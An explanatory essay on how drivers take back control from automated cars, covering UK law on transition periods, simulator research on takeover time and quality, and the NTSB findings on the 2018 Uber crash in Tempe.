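A driver who needs 12 seconds to take over may still be safe after a 10-second deadline. If the car then starts braking at 4 m/s², it slows from 130 to about 101 km/h in two seconds, and the driver can still take control. The main risk at that point comes from traffic behind. A minimum time makes most sense if carmakers must also show that nearly all drivers, including older and disabled ones, can take over safely in the time their cars allow. A single deadline does more harm if the law treats everyone who misses it as at fault, so its legal consequences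 matter as much as its length.

### Responsibility under British law

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "transition period" that begins with the request and ends when the person must have taken control, but it doesn't fix the length in seconds. The Secretary of State must set requirements that, as far as is reasonably practicable, make this period "long enough" for the person to prepare and take over. During the period the car must continue to drive safely and legally. It must signal when the period ends and deal safely with any failure to respond.

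The Act also requires that anyone who might legally be in charge can perceive the request, with particular regard to disabled people. The clause on the length of the period refers only to "the user-in-charge", so it is less clear that the time has to suit the slowest legal user. A British minimum of 15 seconds would be compatible with the UN regulation, which sets only how early the stopping manoeuvre may start.

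The user-in-charge is the person who is in a position to control the car but is not doing so while an authorised system is on. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for offences arising from how the car is driven. It does not cover their condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user can still be prosecuted.

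Suppose the woman on the motorway receives a valid request with a 10-second transition period. If the car illegally crosses a solid line in the sixth second, she has committed no offence. If she takes over in the eighth second and an offence results from what the car did earlier, she is still protected unless her own driving falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This protection matters for a driver who takes the wheel 60 metres from a blocked lane.

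If she has not responded after 10 seconds, she loses her general protection, even if she has not touched the controls. The Act does not treat the car's movements as hers when she did not cause them, so a prosecution would presumably rest on her failure to act. She keeps her protection, however, if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response, for instance by swerving into another vehicle while stopping.

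The burden of proof depends on which protection she claims. To rely on the general protection, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If she argues that the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The car's record of the request could therefore decide the case, and an ordinary driver would need access to it.

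She can also become liable for the position of the stopped car if she "voluntarily departs" from it. Part 2 does not define the phrase, so there is some doubt about whether it covers a person who gets out of a car stranded in a live motorway lane because staying inside seems more dangerous.

Ministers have yet to settle the detailed requirements. The Department for Transport's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* (2025) asked for views on transition demands. A summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, reports that the proposals included a minimum interval. In late September 2026, Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) said that the next consultation was still to come and that wider use of self-driving vehicles was expected from 2027. The British technology trade association techUK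 expects that consultation around the turn of the year, according to its *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

### The cars on sale

heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported in February 2026 that the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS were the only new cars in Germany offering a Level 3 option, and that both makers were dropping it. BMW had introduced its version, Personal Pilot L3, in March 2024 as a €6,000 option that worked at up to 60 km/h. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), the option ends with the revised 7 Series in late April.

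Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in 2022 and later raised its top speed in Germany to 95 km/h. The revised S-Class no longer includes the system, and S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes to drop it from the revised EQS that year too. If Mercedes kept to that plan, none of the three models on heise's list is available new with Level 3 in late 2026. Carmakers in other markets may still sell Level 3 cars, and the German cars already sold with it can stay in use. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025.

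The reasons were largely commercial. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, although BMW would return to it if that changed. S&P Global also cites the systems' limited usefulness and regular deactivation. An option that costs €6,000 and regularly returns the driving to its owner is hard to sell, which gives carmakers an incentive to issue fewer requests to intervene. Doing so is safe only if the car can handle the situations that used to trigger a request.

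Both makers are concentrating for now on more capable Level 2 systems, but WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph), the maximum the UN regulation allows.

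## Experiments on how drivers take back control

UN Regulation 157 requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds for a driver to respond, but its approval tests don't have to include an ordinary driver who has just been reading. Most evidence about what such a driver does comes from experiments, nearly all in driving simulators. Researchers have run well over a hundred of these experiments since 2000, and most have a similar design.

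### A takeover experiment, step by step

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) is a typical example, and many later studies adopted its definitions. The participants were 32 BMW employees with an average age of about 28. They sat in a full-size mock-up car on a moving platform. In a practice drive, they learned how to switch the automation on and off and what a request to intervene looked and sounded like.

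In the main drive, the automated car travelled at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told participants that the system was flawless and that they did not need to monitor it. Participants also did a visually demanding side task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The task ran for 30 seconds at a time with a minute's break in between, and a graph of their score encouraged them to concentrate.

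The hazard came after about 14 minutes on average. A car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking the right-hand lane. At that moment the system issued its request, a tone and an icon on the instrument panel. Half of the participants were then 5 seconds from the crash and the other half 7 seconds, an interval researchers call the time budget. Participants could brake to a stop or steer into the middle lane, which the researchers had kept empty.

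Sensors, cameras and an eye tracker recorded when the driver looked away from the side task, looked at the road, touched the wheel, and then deliberately braked or steered. This last event marks the takeover time. People also nudge the wheel when they grab it, so the researchers counted an input as deliberate only if it turned the wheel by at least 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by at least 10%. Other laboratories use different thresholds, so their takeover times are not strictly comparable.

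As a comparison group, another 17 employees drove the same route by hand and came upon the same crash without a warning tone. Motion sickness and technical problems reduced this group to 13. The researchers also excluded four participants from the automated group because the crash scene had caught their attention in a way that changed their reactions.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Drivers reacted faster with the shorter warning, so it looks better if takeover time is the only measure. With 5 seconds of warning, they first braked after an average of 2.1 seconds and first steered after 2.3 seconds. With 7 seconds of warning, the averages were 3.1 and 3.7 seconds.

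At 120 km/h, a driver who has 5 seconds to take over and brakes after 2.1 seconds is only about 98 metres from the point of collision, and must brake at 5.7 metres per second squared to stop in time. A driver who has 7 seconds and brakes after 3.1 has 130 metres left and needs only 4.3 metres per second squared. Drivers used about half of the two extra seconds to decide what to do, which left them about one more second to act.

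The faster group also made more poor decisions. Three of its 15 drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers who changed lane did not look over their shoulder to check the blind spot. The middle lane was always empty, so counting only collisions would not have revealed this error, which could kill a motorcyclist on a real road.

Gold and colleagues also measured how hard each driver braked or swerved, using the highest acceleration after the request. It averaged 6.8 m/s² with the 5-second warning and 5.7 with the 7-second warning, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 for people who had been driving by hand. These figures show that both automated groups braked or swerved much harder than the manual drivers, even though the manual group was small. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant, so these figures alone don't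 show that 7 seconds is better than 5.

A long takeover time can also be misleading. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel, which makes the takeover slow but probably good. A carmaker could shorten its customers' takeover times by warning them later.

Many studies nevertheless measure only time. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assessed 107 relevant papers in full for *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They excluded 21 for having no objective measure of takeover quality and only seven for having no measure of time.

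### How long driving takes to settle

Manual driving starts with the driver's first deliberate input, but it may stay unsteady for some time afterwards. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports how 37 experienced drivers, with an average age of 47, drove in the minute after the automation switched off. They drove in a simulator at the University of Leeds, on a motorway with gentle curves where the automated car travelled at up to 70 mph (113 km/h).

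Each person made one drive in which the automation switched off every six minutes, and another in which it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. In both, the driver had control for a minute before the automation resumed. For each five-second slice of that minute, the researchers measured how much the car wandered in its lane, how many small steering corrections the driver made, and how much of the time the driver looked at the centre of the road.

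For the first 10 seconds, the car hardly wandered and the drivers made few corrections, probably because the automation had left the car in the middle of the lane and the drivers had barely begun to steer. Wandering and corrections then rose sharply and levelled off only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. A test that measured only the first 10 seconds would have missed the least steady driving.

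Merat and colleagues suggest that about 40 seconds might be a "comfortable transition time". That is a reasonable estimate of how long drivers take to settle down, but a weak basis for a legal minimum. The researchers compared the time slices with one another rather than with the same people's ordinary driving, so the result shows when the steering stopped changing, which may not be when it returned to normal. The motorway was also undemanding, and slightly unsteady steering on such a road is not necessarily dangerous.

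The drivers watched the road more steadily after the regular switch-offs than after those triggered by looking away. The paper concludes that people regain control better when they expect the change. But in the second case the drivers had always just been looking elsewhere, so the experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from that of inattention.

### Takeovers without a hurry

Most takeover requests on a motorway may come for routine reasons, such as nearing the driver's exit, rather than because of a crash ahead. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied these unhurried takeovers, which earlier research had largely neglected. Twenty-six drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and took control when the car prompted them. The requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds in normal motorway conditions, according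 to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

The drivers took much longer to take back control than in the urgent experiments, and those who were reading were slower, with more varied times, than those who were monitoring. The Irish Times reported times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which the median takeover time was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it.

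The slowest time, 25.7 seconds, is striking because the requests came so often. Under the UN timings, a car at 130 km/h can come to a standstill about 19 seconds after an unanswered request, so it could already have stopped before this driver took over. But nobody had asked the driver to hurry. The result shows how long some people take when they see no reason to rush, which is relevant to a planned exit. It is weak evidence of how fast they could respond to an emergency such as a blocked lane.

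### The results of 129 studies

By the end of 2018, researchers had run enough experiments to compare systematically. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which reported 520 average takeover times. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At the slow end, participants had a 60-second countdown to respond.

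The more useful results come from studies that changed only one condition. The table shows the average change in takeover time.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with being alert and having no side task* | 1.19 s slower |
| Surrounding traffic, compared with none* | 0.49 s slower |
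| A visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s faster |
| The second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies for each comparison.

Holding a device has a much larger effect than looking at a screen, perhaps because the driver has to put the device down before taking the wheel. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where a request to take over could be urgent, and suggest that a mounted display may be safer. The UN rule that stops films on the car's own screen does not ban handheld devices.

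People take more time to respond when they have more, so the first row doesn't mean that longer warnings are harmful. Zhang and colleagues draw on a distinction from braking research between how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they want to. An experiment that measures only takeover time can't separate the two.

The effect of traffic on takeover time is less certain. *Determinants of take-over time* reports slower takeovers when other vehicles are around. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, instead associates higher traffic volumes with shorter takeover times. Both could be true, since traffic gives drivers more to look at but can also make the situation more urgent. A single adjustment for traffic in a safety calculation would therefore be hard to justify.

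### Why the slowest drivers matter

Averages like these are useful for comparing designs, but not for setting a safe time limit. The example below uses invented takeover times for 100 drivers who each receive one request. As with real response times, many are short and a few are very long.

| Takeover time | Drivers who take this long | Drivers who take longer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 40 | 60 |
| 3 s | 30 | 30 |
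| 4 s | 15 | 15 |
| 6 s | 10 | 5 |
| 12 s | 4 | 1 |
| 22 s | 1 | 0 |

The average time to take back control is 3.6 seconds. If the car allowed only that long, 30 of the 100 drivers would be too late. With a limit of 7 seconds, five drivers would be too late, and the same five would still be too late with a limit of 10 seconds.

Suppose a new warning sound then makes the fastest 70 drivers respond one second sooner. The average improves to 2.9 seconds, but the sound has helped only drivers who were already quick enough, and the same five people still miss a 10-second limit.

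Leaving out missing responses can hide the problem completely. If the experiment ends after 10 seconds and researchers average only the drivers who responded, they exclude the slowest five and report an average of about 3.1 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that some published averages are too low for this reason. They found that takeover times tended to vary more in groups with a longer average, so the average partly indicates the spread. But crashes may depend on extremely rare cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and Zhang and colleagues state that they cannot determine from their analysis how much time is safe.

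Small experiments rarely include the slowest drivers. If one driver in 100 takes 22 seconds to take back control, a study of 26 people has only about a 23% chance of including such a driver. It would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance. If a fleet of cars issued 10,000 requests a day, about 100 would go to drivers this slow. They need not crash, because the car should stop by itself, but about 100 cars would then be stationary on motorways every day. A carmaker therefore needs to know how many drivers will fail to respond within the time limit, and what happens to them and to the traffic behind.

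Neville Stanton, one of the two Southampton researchers who ran the newspaper experiment, similarly said that designers must accommodate the full range of response times, not only the mean or median.

### Older, sleepy and experienced drivers

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on how quickly drivers took back control, although some of the studies compared groups with average ages of about 20 and 70. Older people may compensate for slower reactions by becoming less absorbed in the side task or by taking over promptly even when they don't need to. Those who volunteer for a simulator are also probably healthier than average. The finding is encouraging for active people in their seventies, but the researchers recommend more studies of drivers over 80. Bazilinskyy and colleagues still cite this 2019 result in the 2026 version of their paper.

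Sleepiness is probably a greater danger than age, but there is less evidence on it. The 1.19-second delay for people with their eyes closed comes from only a few studies, and people told to close their eyes are not necessarily sleepy. Zhang and colleagues thought drowsiness was likely to affect takeover time, but they could not include it as a factor in their wider analysis because many papers did not record it.

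One proposal is for the car to keep the driver alert by talking. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy people felt and how engaged they appeared, but it remains unresolved whether it improved their takeovers. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks the driver to look up from a film, and the driver glances at the road and says "I'm ready." The driver may understand the scene or may only be cooperating. A test of such a system would need to count how often drivers whom the car classifies as ready then drive badly.

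Drivers take back control faster with practice, at least at first. The second takeover in an experiment is about a second quicker than the first, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two road studies from 2023 in which takeover times fell over several rides. Researchers can study how people learn to take over in a few rides, but they need longer studies to find out whether people stay ready after months in which nothing goes wrong. After a year, a driver may have stopped worrying about the system, and a software update may have changed what it can do. Feng calls for long-term studies that include such changes.

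### Taking over without a request

Drivers may also take over without being prompted. This is the right decision when the car has missed something, but it can also interrupt a safe manoeuvre, and the driver may have a less accurate picture of the traffic than the system had.

The Japan Automobile Research Institute studied how drivers take back control on a simulated city street (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024, *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*). A Level 3 car travelling at 40 km/h came up behind a parked vehicle and had to use the oncoming lane to pass it. If the lane was free for long enough, the car slowed down and passed without stopping. Otherwise, it waited behind the parked vehicle for a gap.

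The researchers varied the position of the parked vehicle, the oncoming traffic, and whether another car was in front. The 23 participants, all researchers at the institute, each experienced all 12 combinations. The system could handle every combination safely, but the participants did not know this. They knew that it would never issue a takeover request and that they could intervene whenever they felt the need.

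Drivers intervened in 57 of the 276 passes, or about one in five. In another 108, they wanted to intervene but did not. Oncoming traffic made the largest difference.

| Oncoming traffic | Interventions | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| None nearby | 8 of 92 | 9% |
| Close together, 3 seconds apart | 15 of 92 | 16% |
| Far away, 24 seconds apart | 34 of 92 | 37% |

The distant traffic left a gap of about 266 metres. The car treated this as too short to pass at low speed and waited. Participants said they worried that the car could not detect vehicles so far away. Some also complained that its display did not show all the oncoming vehicles, so they could not tell whether the car had detected the ones they could see.

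Muslim and colleagues conclude that drivers took over because they thought the system was driving unsafely, not because they wanted to attempt passes that the system classified as unsafe. Many of the drivers' comments fit this explanation, but impatience may also have played a part. Drivers completed the pass significantly faster than the car only when the oncoming vehicles were far away, and some said they would take control when the system was too slow or cautious. A better display would do little about impatience, though it might reassure drivers who were worried about safety.

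The timing of an intervention also matters, because a driver who takes over in the oncoming lane has to finish the manoeuvre and can no longer simply wait behind the parked vehicle. The paper's abstract says that all the interventions happened as the car approached the parked vehicle, but the detailed results show that only about half did. Another 32% happened as the car moved into the oncoming lane, 5% as it passed the parked vehicle and 12% as it returned to its own lane.

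The one-in-five figure is not a reliable estimate for the public, because the participants were experts who knew that any intervention was up to them, and each drive was short enough for them to watch the road throughout. People absorbed in a film might intervene less often, but they might also look up halfway through a pass and grab the wheel in alarm.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues saw similar behaviour on real roads. They put eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, in the back of a modified car in congested traffic, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the view ahead. A hidden professional driver drove the car, and an experimenter triggered the takeover requests with a concealed keyboard, a method researchers call Wizard of Oz.

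The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests. They also took control 43 times without a request, according to Bazilinskyy and colleagues in an earlier version of the paper. Many of these takeovers happened when the experimenter let a situation develop, for instance by allowing a long gap to open up ahead. The assessors wanted to know why the car was asking them to take over, and they kept watching the traffic while the automation was on. The paper therefore suggests that examiners should judge how well drivers anticipate problems as well as how they respond to requests.

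That would be a sensible way to assess a cautious driver, but Level 3 requires less of drivers. The assessors were also unusually likely to watch the road, because they judge driving for a living and the researchers had asked them to describe their thoughts aloud. The two versions of the paper differ on the assessors' instructions. In the earlier version, their main task was to monitor the system and take over when necessary, while the 2026 version says that they did not have to keep their eyes on the road. They also took over by pressing two buttons and never steered the car, so the study provides no evidence about takeover quality.

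### Choosing scenarios from possible mistakes

Drivers can also make mistakes in situations that don't involve crashes or parked vehicles, but experimenters can test only a few situations on real people. Researchers at the University of Warwick propose working backwards from possible mistakes. *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, their paper, builds on Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of finding unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, including its human operators.

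The analysts begin with an unsafe action and ask what the driver must have believed for it to seem safe. They then look for possible causes of that belief and recreate them in a test. The paper's main example involves a safety driver, who supervises a prototype Level 4 vehicle.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action | The safety driver brakes too late before a roundabout, while the ADS is off |
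| False beliefs | The ADS is on, it will slow the vehicle down, and the roundabout is still far away |
| Reason for the beliefs | The driver relies on the ADS status shown on the display |
| Possible cause | The display updates late |
| Trigger in the test | Engineers delay the display as the vehicle approaches the roundabout |
| Pass criteria | The driver does not form the false beliefs, and the reason for them does not arise |

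Engineers then add the road layout, weather and other traffic, and vary the details most relevant to the mistake, such as the vehicle's speed and its distance from the roundabout.

The same steps would work for a Level 3 car. A driver might take the wheel after a request and then let go, believing that the car was still steering. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a 2025 road study that found this kind of confusion about the car's mode after Level 3 driving. The trigger could be an "automation on" icon that stays lit three seconds too long. A list of traffic events is unlikely to produce this scenario, because the traffic need not do anything unusual.

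The pass criteria are hard to apply because a tester cannot observe what a driver believes. The tester can pause the simulator and ask the driver who is in control, but the question may alert the driver. Drivers' braking also may not match their beliefs. One driver may wrongly think the ADS is on but brake early out of caution, while another may know it is off and still brake late. Testers would catch both cases by recording braking as well as belief.

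The method also depends on analysts' ability to imagine mistakes. Bazilinskyy and colleagues mention one analysis of an automated lane keeping system that identified 87 potential unsafe control actions, each of which could have several causes. Testers must choose among these. Because they select scenarios for how dangerous they are, testers can't tell from the results how often drivers would make the mistakes in ordinary use.

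### From the simulator to the road

The most common objection to this research is that a simulator carries no danger. Participants who know they can't be hurt may not hurry, and may swerve more readily than in real traffic. Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of an effect more than its size. If holding a phone delays drivers in taking back control in a simulator, it probably does so on the road too, though perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

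Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which drivers took over faster on the road than in a simulator, so the typical driver may take over faster than simulator results suggest. But experimenters can't confront a driver with a crash 5 seconds ahead on a public motorway, so road studies mostly cover easier takeovers and don't show how well people handle hard ones. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car.

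Participants also expect to take over. Gold's drivers had practised with the signal less than an hour before they needed it, and the Southampton drivers never waited more than 45 seconds for a request. The Dutch assessors received a request about every seven minutes on average. Of the 129 studies, 92 exposed the same people to more than one condition, which usually means more than one takeover. Researchers can reduce the effect of repeated takeovers by analysing only each person's first, as the Leeds team did, although its participants had already used the simulator in two earlier experiments.

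Long, uneventful use is hard to reproduce in experiments. An example is the repetitive work of the test operator who was not watching the road before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Current Level 3 cars hand back control fairly often, which gives their drivers practice. A more capable system would issue fewer takeover requests, and its drivers would be less prepared for each one.

Cars in everyday use could supply some of the missing evidence. The takeover records that UN Regulation 157 requires need only be accurate to within a second. That is too coarse to compare two warning sounds but precise enough to count the drivers who took longer than about 10 seconds, and those drivers would not have been expecting an experiment. However, the records would provide little information about how well drivers took over, and fewer new cars will produce them because BMW and Mercedes are withdrawing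 their current systems.

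## The 2018 Tempe crash: a test operator and a pedestrian

A prototype automated car on a public road often carries a test operator, an employee who watches the road and takes over when the system makes a mistake. The job is difficult because a prototype may not detect its own mistakes and so may never alert the operator.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a prototype automated car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person inside. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport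 accidents. The investigators had the car's data, video of Vasquez during the drive, and records of what her phone was streaming.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing from the central reservation, which was on the car's left, at a place with no pedestrian crossing. The car was in the right-hand lane. The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
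|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 71 km/h | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object, predicted to stay still |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle, predicted to stay still |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle, predicted to drive along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
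| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle, predicted to stay still |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle, predicted to ride along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay before braking begins |
| About 1 | | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
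| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Vasquez starts to steer left, which switches the system off |
| 0 | 63 km/h | Impact |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed somewhat before then, but mainly because it was approaching a junction where it was due to turn right.

Fortune (2018) reported the preliminary findings that the system recognized an emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and was not designed to alert the operator. The final report changed the time to 1.2 seconds and recorded that the system did alert the operator, but late. The correction makes little practical difference, because even the faster group in the simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues took about ten times as long to start braking as Vasquez had between the alert and the impact.

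### Why the software did not predict the crossing

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to avoid her, but the software failed to classify her correctly or predict her path.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. Each type had a typical goal, so the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It could not work out movement from a single position, so it treated the object as stationary. If the classification then stayed the same for a moment, the software applied the typical goal and predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane, beside the car. Neither prediction put her in front of the car, although she was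 walking steadily towards its lane at roughly 6 km/h.

The software could recognise pedestrians, but it never recognised Herzberg as one. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could still project their path from their movement, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

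Uber knew that pedestrians might cross the road away from crossings. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they had met such pedestrians. Uber had also prepared its operators for this hazard by training them on a closed course with motorised dummies that moved out in front of the car, but its software was not designed to account for it.

### One second without braking

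Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because the prototype sometimes detected dangers that did not exist, and braking hard for each of them could have caused other crashes. During that second, the software checked the hazard and searched for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

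If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gently. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Removing only the delay would have helped little. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Had it started braking at once, it would still have hit her at more than 50 km/h under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, 20 m/s² per second, the impact speed would have been about 36 km/h. The software needed to predict her path sooner as well as brake harder.

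The Volvo also had its own emergency braking for pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash by changing its radar frequencies and working with Volvo on which command should take priority.

### The operator and her employer

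Vasquez looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. On her first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of Mill Avenue.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on Herzberg would have been within the area that drivers normally scan. The estimate is cautious because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, even though a braking car travels only about half the distance in that time that it would at a steady speed.

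The car's video made the road look much darker than it was. Herzberg is visible in it for only the last 2 seconds, but when police repeated the scene at the same time of night, an officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. A tester who judged visibility from the video alone would have wrongly excused the operator.

Two accounts agree that Vasquez was not watching the road but differ on what she was looking at. The NTSB concluded that it was her personal phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee. The difference matters for blame, and also for prevention, since a ban on personal phones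 would not stop an employer's messages from distracting an operator.

The NTSB attributed Vasquez's long distraction to automation complacency, which means poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Research in aviation and industrial control shows that people become worse at catching failures as the failures become rarer. Complacency is compatible with deliberate rule-breaking, such as starting a television show just before a drive, because someone who expects nothing to happen has less reason to obey the rules.

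Uber could have checked whether operators were using their phones, because each car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The checks were too selective to give a reliable estimate of how common phone use was, but the violations should have prompted the company to look further. Nobody appears to have reviewed any video of Vasquez before the crash, and she had received a performance reward a few months earlier.

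Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. The second person had noted unusual events on a laptop, and a simpler tablet let one operator do both jobs. This allowed Uber to run more cars, but it removed a second observer who might have objected to the television show. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car.

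The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan. The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there as contributing factors. Crossing there was illegal, and the NTSB linked her decision to methamphetamine in her blood. But a test programme has to allow for such decisions. The central reservation had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, though signs directed pedestrians to the crossing 116 metres away.

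### The crash as a logical scenario

A functional version of the scenario might read: "At night, a pedestrian pushes a bicycle across a main road, away from any crossing, while the test operator is looking down." The ranges below are illustrative.

| Quantity | Logical scenario | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of the pedestrian's path to the road | 60 to 120 degrees | About 90 degrees |
| Pedestrian's speed | 3 to 8 km/h | About 6 km/h |
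| What the pedestrian is pushing | Nothing, a bicycle, a pushchair or a shopping trolley | A bicycle without side reflectors |
| Car's speed | 40 to 72 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Light | Day, dusk, lit night or unlit night | Lit night |
| When the operator looks down | 0 to 8 s before the car would reach the pedestrian | About 6 s before |
| How long the operator looks down | 0 to 10 s | About 5 s |

Volvo simulated part of this scenario for the investigation. It varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle across 20 versions and calculated how the car's original safety systems would have responded if nobody had touched the controls. The car avoided her in 17 versions, mostly by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulated warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Volvo was assessing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly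 and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided better evidence by repeating the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

A tester should time each step between detection and response, because a final result of "collision" doesn't show where the time went.

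| Interval | Time at Tempe |
|---|---|
| First detection to first prediction of a collision | 4.4 s |
| Prediction of a collision to alert | 1.0 s |
| Alert to impact | 0.2 s |
| Operator's eyes back on the road to first steering input | About 1 s |

The tester should also record the closest approach or the impact speed, every change of classification, and where the operator was looking throughout. On a test track, the tester could use an eye tracker to release the dummy when the operator looks away. Operators should first drive many uneventful laps and should not know that a dummy is coming. They will probably still be more alert than on a normal shift, so the tester needs recordings from real shifts to estimate how often and for how long operators look away.

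### How both could pass separately

Suppose Uber had first tested the car with a pedestrian dummy and an attentive operator. If the car had failed to predict the dummy's path, the operator would have braked in time, and the car would have passed a test that checked only for contact. The car would also have passed a separate test of its braking delay if that test checked that it did not brake hard for false alarms.

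Vasquez could have passed a separate test of the operator. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was switching off, and she took control 3 seconds later. She had also passed a training course that included dummies crossing the road. She could respond to an alert and to a hazard she was looking for, but in the crash she needed to notice a hazard she was not expecting, without a useful alert.

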